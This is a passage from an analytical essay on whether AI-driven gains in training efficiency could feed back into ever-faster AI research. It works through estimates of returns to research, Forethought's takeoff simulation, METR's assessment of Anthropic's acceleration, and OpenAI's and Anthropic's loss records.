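| Experiments at fixed capability | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1 |

All three counts imply acceleration if training efficiency grows tenfold a year, but only the first does if it grows threefold. With raw compute or fixed-capability experiments, progress accelerates only if the yearly gain exceeds about 7.4-fold. That threshold is below Ho's best guess of tenfold but above most measurements that don't involve catching up with the leaders.

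Without AI labour, reducing the compute needed per experiment seems much less likely to make progress accelerate. If experiments at fixed capability are the right measure, this loop needs an r of 2.2, twice the highest value in the bottom row. If this loop could make progress accelerate with constant staff and chips, progress should have accelerated sharply while companies were tripling both, but Ho and colleagues found no clear sign of that in their data up to 2023. Aschenbrenner's extra order of magnitude of experiments therefore probably can't start an intelligence explosion, though it may help sustain one.

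The first row is the exception. If laboratories have always had to make experiments larger as the frontier moved, they have never fully benefited from experiments needing less compute, and freezing the frontier would let them. Even then, the savings in compute per experiment would be enough on their own only if r were above 2.2, which would require efficiency to have been growing at least 3.8-fold a year.

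In the Epoch AI essay on software progress, Ho says raising the estimated yearly gain from threefold to tenfold should increase estimates of r several-fold, but in the steady-growth formula it only about doubles them, because the formula uses logarithms. Ho also thinks existing estimates could be far too high, because they credit researchers with gains that came from training at larger scale. He leans against an explosion and puts the chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year at about 15%.

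The scale problem could lower r a lot. Cunningham and colleagues quote the MIT team's figures as 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale and 1.5-fold at small scale. If research input triples each year, r would be 0.8 at frontier scale and 0.4 at small scale. Davidson's proposed correction would lower r much less.

Researchers might also change what they look for. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected to have more chips every year. With a fixed stock of chips, laboratories would have more reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs, as academics already do. If they succeeded, r would fall less than the historical record suggests, but nobody knows how many such methods exist.

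### How much research does a better model add?

A tenfold gain in training efficiency may not produce ten times as much AI labour, so Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate the effect of better models directly. A tenfold increase in training compute raises a model's score by about 15 points, and they assume that a tenfold efficiency gain does the same. If r is about 1, progress accelerates when each extra point raises research productivity by at least 15%, because that compounds over 15 points to roughly the tenfold increase in research input needed at that value of r.

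Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic staff have since reported that a recent Claude model makes them four times as productive. Taken at face value, this means productivity rises 9% per point, or 3.7-fold for a tenfold efficiency gain. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high and conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself. But they also think the loop is getting stronger, and an average over more than a year could hide a recent increase.

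The conclusion depends on how fast efficiency has been growing. If it has grown tenfold a year, r is 2.1, and a tenfold gain has to raise research input only threefold. The reported 3.7-fold gain would be enough if it applied to all research input, but it is a gain in labour productivity, and labour is only part of that input. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, research input rises only about twofold, which is too little in both cases.

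### Forethought's simulation

The estimates so far address whether the loop speeds up or slows down. In August 2025, Forethought simulated how fast and how far it might go once AI can replace every researcher at a company. The scenario starts with 30 equally capable AI systems for each human researcher, all thinking 30 times as fast. Chips and experiment compute stay fixed, so only research labour grows as software improves.

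| Input to the simulation | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2-fold | 8-fold | 32-fold |
| Returns to research labour | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Doublings in pace when parallel labour doubles | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Room left before software reaches its limits | 6 OOMs | 11 OOMs | 16 OOMs |

Forethought's version of r counts only labour, so its threshold is 1. Because Forethought gives labour and experiments equal weight, its middle value of 1.2 is equivalent to an r of 2.4 with a threshold of 2.

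The figure of 1.2 starts as 1.4, an estimate from computer vision. Forethought doubles it because more efficient training also produces more capable researchers, then raises it to about 4 to include improvements made after pretraining. Forethought then lowers the figure to 3 because experiment compute stops growing, to 1.7 because the scale of the hardware also stops growing, and to 1.2 because good ideas will have become scarcer by the time AI automates research. Small changes in these steps can reverse the conclusion. For example, small machine-learning experiments suggest multiplying by 1.7 instead of 2 to account for more capable researchers, which would have made the final figure 1.02.

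The simulation repeatedly draws random values for the four inputs from these ranges and records how much progress follows. A year of progress means a year at the recent overall rate, which is about one order of magnitude of effective compute.

| Progress from software alone | Within a year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

Forethought rounds the yearly results to about 60% and 20%, and warns against trusting the exact numbers.

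The yearly results would be almost the same if progress stayed at its initial pace all year, so acceleration adds little to them. Forethought attributes half of recent progress to software, so making three years of overall progress in one year requires software to improve at six times its recent pace. The assumed range for the initial speed-up alone gives a 60% chance of at least that, and a 17% chance of the 20-fold speed-up needed for ten years of progress. Someone who doubts that automation would immediately make software progress much faster should reject the 60% figure, whatever they think about r.

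Feedback matters more for the four-month results. At a constant pace, the chance of three years of progress in four months would be 21% instead of 41%, and ten years of progress in that time would be impossible within the assumed range. The most sudden explosions in the simulation therefore require strong feedback as well as a fast initial pace.

The loop would be stronger if experiments needed less compute as software improved. Across Forethought's range, returns to research labour are above the threshold 58% of the time. If the number of experiments doubled whenever software did, the threshold would fall by half and the figure would rise to 90%. That 90% is an upper limit, because the number of experiments would double only when training efficiency did, and Forethought counts each doubling of training efficiency as nearly three doublings of software, to reflect the cleverer researchers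 it produces. At this slower rate, the figure would be about 72%.

Other assumptions have the opposite effect. Less capable AI systems may find the easiest improvements before full automation begins. Forethought tested one version with a gradual build-up and another in which the laboratory has to retrain its models, and reports that neither changed the broad conclusion.

### How far can efficiency rise?

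No loop can continue forever, because some computation is always necessary. In Forethought's simulation, returns to research fall steadily as software approaches its limits, reaching zero at the limits. If returns start at 1.2, they drop below 1 a sixth of the way there. If software starts 11 orders of magnitude from its limits, progress would accelerate for fewer than two of them and then slow down, although it would still be much faster than today.

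The estimate of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude comes from comparing AI training with human learning. Forethought assumes that the first fully automated researchers take 10²⁸ FLOP to train and that a human brain uses about 10²⁴ FLOP to learn over a lifetime. Allowing for uncertainty, AI training would have to become 2 to 6 orders of magnitude more efficient to match a person's learning.

Forethought then adds 4 to 10 more orders of magnitude for improvements on human learning. People hear and read far less than might be ideal for a brain of their size, spend much of that time on irrelevant subjects and rarely have the best possible teacher. Software also isn't limited by the size of a skull, and copies of an AI could exchange information directly. Forethought multiplies guesses for each of these advantages, gets a maximum of 14 orders of magnitude, and reduces it to 10 in case some of the advantages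 overlap. These numbers are very speculative, and Forethought calls them a massive remaining uncertainty. Even the low total estimate of 6 exceeds any gain in training efficiency that researchers have directly observed.

These limits describe how much better a model could become with the same training compute. They don't imply that a laboratory could run its experiments with a millionth of the compute or less. After a gain of 16 orders of magnitude, an experiment that now takes 10²⁰ FLOP would need only 10,000 FLOP, too few to adjust each parameter of even a small language model once. The number of experiments would therefore stop growing in proportion to efficiency long before that point.

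Bottlenecks could also end the acceleration early. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system with two necessary processes, only one of which AI can improve. If each process uses half the compute, even an infinite improvement in one at most doubles overall efficiency. Code that runs chips at 50% of their peak speed has the same twofold limit. Progress could then accelerate for a while and stall until AI learned to improve whatever remained.

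Forethought cites a survey of algorithms from across computer science, judged on very large problems. Over several decades, about a quarter doubled in efficiency more than once a year on average, while nearly half hardly improved.

### Measuring r directly

Besides randomised compute budgets, Ho and Whitfill propose testing how well methods found in small runs work in large ones, and separating the effects of data from those of algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying both labour and compute. Because paying many teams of people would be expensive, they propose using AI agents instead. A still cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

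A laboratory could measure λ by doubling both inputs, but r also depends on φ, and measuring φ requires comparing easier and harder starting points. The laboratory could give the same agents and the same number of experiments to two projects, one starting from old training methods and the other from methods four times as efficient. If the second project takes twice as long as the first to double efficiency, then 4^(1−φ) = 2, so φ is 0.5. If doubling the agents and experiments makes progress 1.4 times as fast, λ is also 0.5, and r is 1.

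The agents might remember how people improved the old methods, which would make the first project look too easy and φ look too low. The laboratory could reduce this problem by using its own unpublished methods for both starting points and keeping them out of the agents' training data.

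## Is the loop visible inside AI companies?

If efficiency gains are feeding back into experiments, a company's records should show both that training efficiency is rising faster than new chips and staff can explain, and that each experiment takes less compute, so the same chips can run more of them. Faster progress alone wouldn't be enough to show this, because a company can also speed up by buying chips for research or by giving more of the work to AI systems.

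Greenblatt's formula for research speed has a place for all three explanations. With B for the physical compute a laboratory spends on experiments and c for the compute each experiment takes, it becomes

speed = labour^0.55 × (B/c)^0.45

Help from AI raises labour, new chips raise B, and reinvested efficiency gains lower c. Research goes twice as fast with 3.5 times the labour, with 4.7 times the chips for experiments, or with experiments that each take about a fifth of the compute. Someone who sees only the doubling can't tell which of these happened.

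### Anthropic's faster year

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of one company's pace. METR's team spent 11 weeks at the company, from 12 August to 29 October, and was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on training compute, staff numbers, AI use and the test scores of unreleased models. But Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the team did not have unrestricted access to those models or to internal systems.

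METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. The estimate comes from AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and depends on how the analyst draws the trend.

| Analysis of the scores | Pace since the change, relative to before |
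|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's alternative choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| dprkay, a one-off jump and then a steeper trend | 1.63 |
| dprkay, the same with a ten-week delay | 1.69 |

METR gives two possible explanations for the 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

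The last two rows come from *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), where dprkay had an AI model redraw METR's graph under several assumptions. They reflect a suspicion that Claude Mythos, a new and more powerful class of model, raised Anthropic's scores once and that the underlying pace changed less. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that a single jump could fit the public models alone, but argues that the scores of the unreleased ones rule it out. dprkay's version with both a jump and a steeper trend fits the data quite well.

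METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Effective compute is efficiency (A) times training compute (C), so if capabilities rise faster while C stays on its old trend, the extra progress has to come from A. A includes better reinforcement learning as well as better pretraining, and METR measured it in test scores, not in FLOP saved. With that caveat, this is good evidence that efficiency at Anthropic has been rising faster than before.

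Improvement in methods must have accelerated by more than the overall pace of progress did, because larger training runs also contribute to progress. If those runs keep growing at their old rate, the overall pace doubles only when methods improve 2.5 times as fast as before (if methods supply two-thirds of ordinary progress) or 3 times as fast (if half). Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, gives the same range in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026).

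Cotra widens the estimated speed-up to between 2-fold and 3-fold to allow for uncertainty, then calculates how much labour would have to increase to produce it. If labour and experiment compute matter equally and experiment compute stays on its old trend, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or 4-fold to 9-fold. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra settles on about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a 12-fold boost from the company's internal models.

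The agreement is less impressive than it looks because the calculation assumes that only labour rose above its trend. An increase of about 3.2-fold in both labour and experiments, relative to trend, would have had the same effect as a tenfold increase in labour alone.

### Where did the extra research come from?

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but it is much less sure of this than of the acceleration itself. It thinks other causes probably influenced the first months, in late 2025. Of the 11 researchers METR quotes, dprkay counts two who mentioned hiring, one of whom called it the largest factor. Another researcher favoured a non-AI explanation that Anthropic had blacked out.

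Outsiders can examine the published scores but can't check the 80%. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the reasons for crediting AI. It said it wanted to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

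Anthropic's faster progress could also be explained without any help from AI. nostalgebraist (2024) discusses this explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of notes begun that year, in a note written after METR's assessment. OpenAI's scores on the Epoch index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. Anthropic's scores did not speed up until late 2025, also by a factor of about two. Each company has therefore sped up once, and Anthropic may have benefited from the same technique a year later. On this account, its faster progress is real but comes from one large discovery rather than a loop.

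Tadepalli accepts the speed-up and disputes who should get the credit. If AI makes every researcher K times as productive, he argues, the company has K times as many ideas to test and a strong incentive to provide K times the compute for testing them. Research speed then rises by

K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K

On a logarithmic scale, 55% of that comes from labour and 45% from compute. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the argument, applies this split to METR's 80%, attributing 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to experiment compute and leaving 20% unexplained.

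METR's finding about training compute doesn't contradict this, because a company can expand the compute for its experiments without growing its training runs any faster. Some of the employees METR quotes describe running more experiments. One said that people can now "spam 10 ideas" and see what works, and another said that code no longer limits the work and only ideas and compute do.

But Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives and has no measurement of it. The inference assumes that each additional unit of compute costs the same as the last. If the cost of the next unit instead grows as B^m, and the company values every increase in research speed equally, the best response to more productive researchers is

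B ∝ labour^(0.55/(0.55 + m))

If each unit of compute costs the same, m is 0 and compute grows as fast as labour. If the cost of the next unit rises 2.5-fold with every doubling of compute, m is about 1.3, and a company whose researchers became ten times as productive should only double its experiment compute. AI then accounts for 80% of the combined contribution of labour and compute, the figure Barlark reports for this case. Under the accounting that gave 44%, AI's share of the whole acceleration would be 64%.

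A slow response would also favour AI, but the 80% figure for AI would require Anthropic to have made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year. Tadepalli finds that hard to believe, since the company presumably reviews its compute allocation every month. The result also depends on the exponents, but he argues that METR's figure would hold only if labour had a weight of about 90%, whereas companies spend more on research compute than on staff.

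Anthropic's spending gives him only weak support. Epoch AI estimated that the company spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025. If two-thirds of the $8.9 billion that Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026 went to R&D, its R&D compute spending was growing about fourfold a year, no faster than its total compute spending has grown since 2023. There would then be little extra research compute to explain a faster pace. But total spending in the third quarter was higher than in the whole first half, and the share that went to experiments is not public.

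Part of the dispute is about what "due to AI" means. If Anthropic bought research chips because AI had given its staff more ideas to test, METR could reasonably credit AI with the whole effect, while Tadepalli would still be right about what the chips contributed. The distinction matters for regulation because a limit on R&D compute would do little to reduce the acceleration if labour alone drove it, but much more if the extra labour was useful only with the extra chips.

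Tadepalli's formula has no separate term for c, the compute each experiment takes, though changes in c could have a large effect. Suppose training efficiency used to grow threefold a year, and its logarithmic growth rate then became 2.5 times as high, making growth nearly 16-fold a year. After one year, methods would be 5.2 times as efficient as the old trend predicted. If the whole gain reached experiments at a fixed level of capability, research would go 2.1 times as fast as without the extra gain, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

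That is an upper estimate, since some of the gain comes from post-training and may not reduce the compute that experiments need. Any compute savings could have helped sustain the acceleration but not start it, because they could only have resulted from it. In Tadepalli's breakdown, any such help would appear as a contribution from AI or new chips.

### OpenAI's loss record

OpenAI's published losses come closer to the definition of an efficiency gain, because they measure how well each base model predicts the same sample of code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the losses of the 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the ratio could be anywhere from four to ten, depending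 on how one fits the trend. On the fitted lines, loss fell further in the nine months after the break than in the three years before it.

A lower loss can't show whether OpenAI found better methods or used more chips, because loss depends on effective compute, E, which combines the two.

Even E is hard to recover. If the loss follows the usual curve, L₀ + kE^(−γ), then it falls at the rate

γ × (L − L₀) × (growth rate of E)

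As L approaches L₀, the unavoidable loss, each tenfold increase in E reduces the loss by less. So a sevenfold steeper fall in loss means that the logarithm of E has been growing more than seven times as fast. A rough illustration uses γ = 0.093, from the MIT team's Transformer curve, and losses of 0.9 before the break and 0.8 after it. With no unavoidable loss, effective compute would have grown 1.3-fold a year before the break and 8-fold a year after it. With an unavoidable loss of 0.5, it would have grown 1.8-fold a year before and 270-fold a year after. Dividing any of these figures between A and C would also require the training compute of each model.

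The low figures before 2026 are as odd as the high ones after it. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that GPT-5.2's loss is little better than GPT-4's, despite almost three years between them. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 until GPT-5.3 came from post-training and reasoning.

That long flat stretch suggests a simpler explanation than a loop. OpenAI may have solved its pretraining problems, applied a backlog of ordinary human research and then used compute that it could not exploit before. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, calls this the hypothesis to beat. OpenAI was widely understood to have failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw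 estimates that five or six months separate Spud from GPT-6.2, enough for another large run of three or four months.

This would account for much of the break. If part of the fall since February 2026 makes up for the two slow years before it, it makes sense to average over the whole period. Loss fell by about 0.06 a year from February 2024 to November 2026, well under half the rate after the break. gw doesn't claim the explanation is certain. One way to test it is to wait and see whether the fast decline lasts, as it should if the cause is a loop but not if it is a backlog. OpenAI has reported an even lower loss for an internal model that METR left out of its fit, but one more model could still be part of the catching up.

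There are also doubts about the measurement. Mowshowitz says the figures may not correct for a change of tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. But a tokenizer change in 2024 would distort the early part of the record more than it would distort a break in 2026. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz thinks that unlikely. OpenAI admits that its sample of code is small.

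Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan published on 4 December 2026, is a useful comparison because it has no such flat stretch. The loss kept falling before 2026 and appears to have fallen faster since, but Techkoll reports that METR finds the change less clear than OpenAI's. That is roughly what one would expect if a backlog explains part of OpenAI's break and a general acceleration explains the rest. The two companies used different text, so the sizes of the changes aren't directly comparable.

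### Gains that loss leaves out

Loss also omits the gains from reinforcement learning, which can be very large. Lorica notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, yet scored 127 and 149 on capability. Cunningham and colleagues use 15 points per tenfold increase in training compute, so the 22-point difference is equivalent to about 1.5 orders of magnitude more compute. Kaplan describes the same pattern at Anthropic, where large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised capability scores but hardly changed the loss.

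The opposite happened in early 2026, when OpenAI's loss record bent sharply without a matching break in either the Epoch Capabilities Index or METR's own capability index. In a note on 5 December, three METR researchers offered a possible explanation. Models differ both in the strength of their base model and in how well they use a long series of output tokens to work through a problem, and OpenAI's models have relied on the two to different degrees over time. A lower loss need not produce a break in test scores if the ability to use output tokens improves more slowly at the same time.

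At OpenAI the loss bends but the capability indexes don't, while at Anthropic the capability index bends more clearly than the loss. A general feedback loop in training efficiency should eventually show up in both measures at both companies. These mixed results don't rule out such a loop, because a company can focus on pretraining one year and reinforcement learning the next, but they make a single dramatic curve weak evidence for it.

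### Google DeepMind's steady pace

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more compute and organisational investment.

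A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The News International reported the remark in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026).

The two statements can both be true. If new ideas keep getting harder to find, research input has to grow to hold the pace steady. AI could supply much of that growth, and so be a major factor in the gains, without making progress faster than when the growth came from hiring. The laboratory may also have changed its assessment between the two statements. In either case, heavy use of AI to write code is poor evidence of a loop, since DeepMind used AI heavily in this way without seeing an acceleration.

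### Can AI systems find the next method?

A loop that no longer depends on human researchers also needs AI systems that can turn experiments into new training methods. Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests this. It gives AI agents a research problem that people recently solved in a paper the models have never seen, and compares the agents' best method with the human one. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports early results for one of these human methods, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

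At best, the agents achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, despite running experiments with thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time. The test is demanding because the agents have to produce the idea as well as the code. It also compares them with a single innovation that people chose to publish because it worked, and most human attempts would presumably score badly against it too. The result came out in October 2026, before the newest models, so the score may already be out of date.

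It is compatible with a large speed-up at Anthropic, because people there can still supply the ideas while AI does most of the coding and runs the tests. That would fit with the researcher now feeling limited by ideas and compute.

AI systems do better at speeding up an existing program. The pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) gave participants eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, assigned at random. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

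Random assignment makes this study better evidence of cause than anything in the company records. The task is also relevant to the loop, since a faster fine-tuning script reduces the compute needed for every later experiment that uses it. But the study ended when the participants had sped up the script. To test reinvestment, METR would have had to give them the saved chip-hours for a second round of research and see how much more they found.

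### Which part of the loop does each item test?

The loop exists only if efficiency gains allow more experiments, those experiments speed up research, and faster research produces larger efficiency gains.

| Evidence | Link it bears on | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| METR on Anthropic | Faster research to efficiency | Capability scores stand in for efficiency, and the evidence on causes is hidden |
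| Tadepalli on experiment compute | Experiments to research speed | He infers the extra compute, and it comes from chips, not efficiency gains |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's loss records | Faster research to efficiency | Loss combines methods with physical compute |
| Google DeepMind's statements | Faster research to efficiency | The company reports a steady pace but not its research inputs |
| Owen and Bye on InnovationEval | Experiments to efficiency, with AI doing the research | One innovation |
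| METR's fixed research task | Labour to efficiency | Nobody reinvests the saving |

The table contains no direct evidence that efficiency gains lead to more experiments, which is the link Aschenbrenner's sentence describes. Anthropic's employees say they run more experiments, but that could be because AI writes the code, because the company has more chips, or because each run needs less compute.

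Limits on loss, which companies are discussing for other reasons, could provide a test of the loop. Pachocki wants developers to agree on such limits and hold their models there until they can understand and monitor them well enough. One problem, which Lorica attributes to Anthropic, is that companies could use the wait to find better ways to train. In effect, the pretraining frontier would stay fixed, and each efficiency gain would free compute for experiments. If a company also kept its research chips, staff and AI models fixed, and the compute needed to reach the limit still fell faster each quarter, the most likely cause would be experiments needing less compute.
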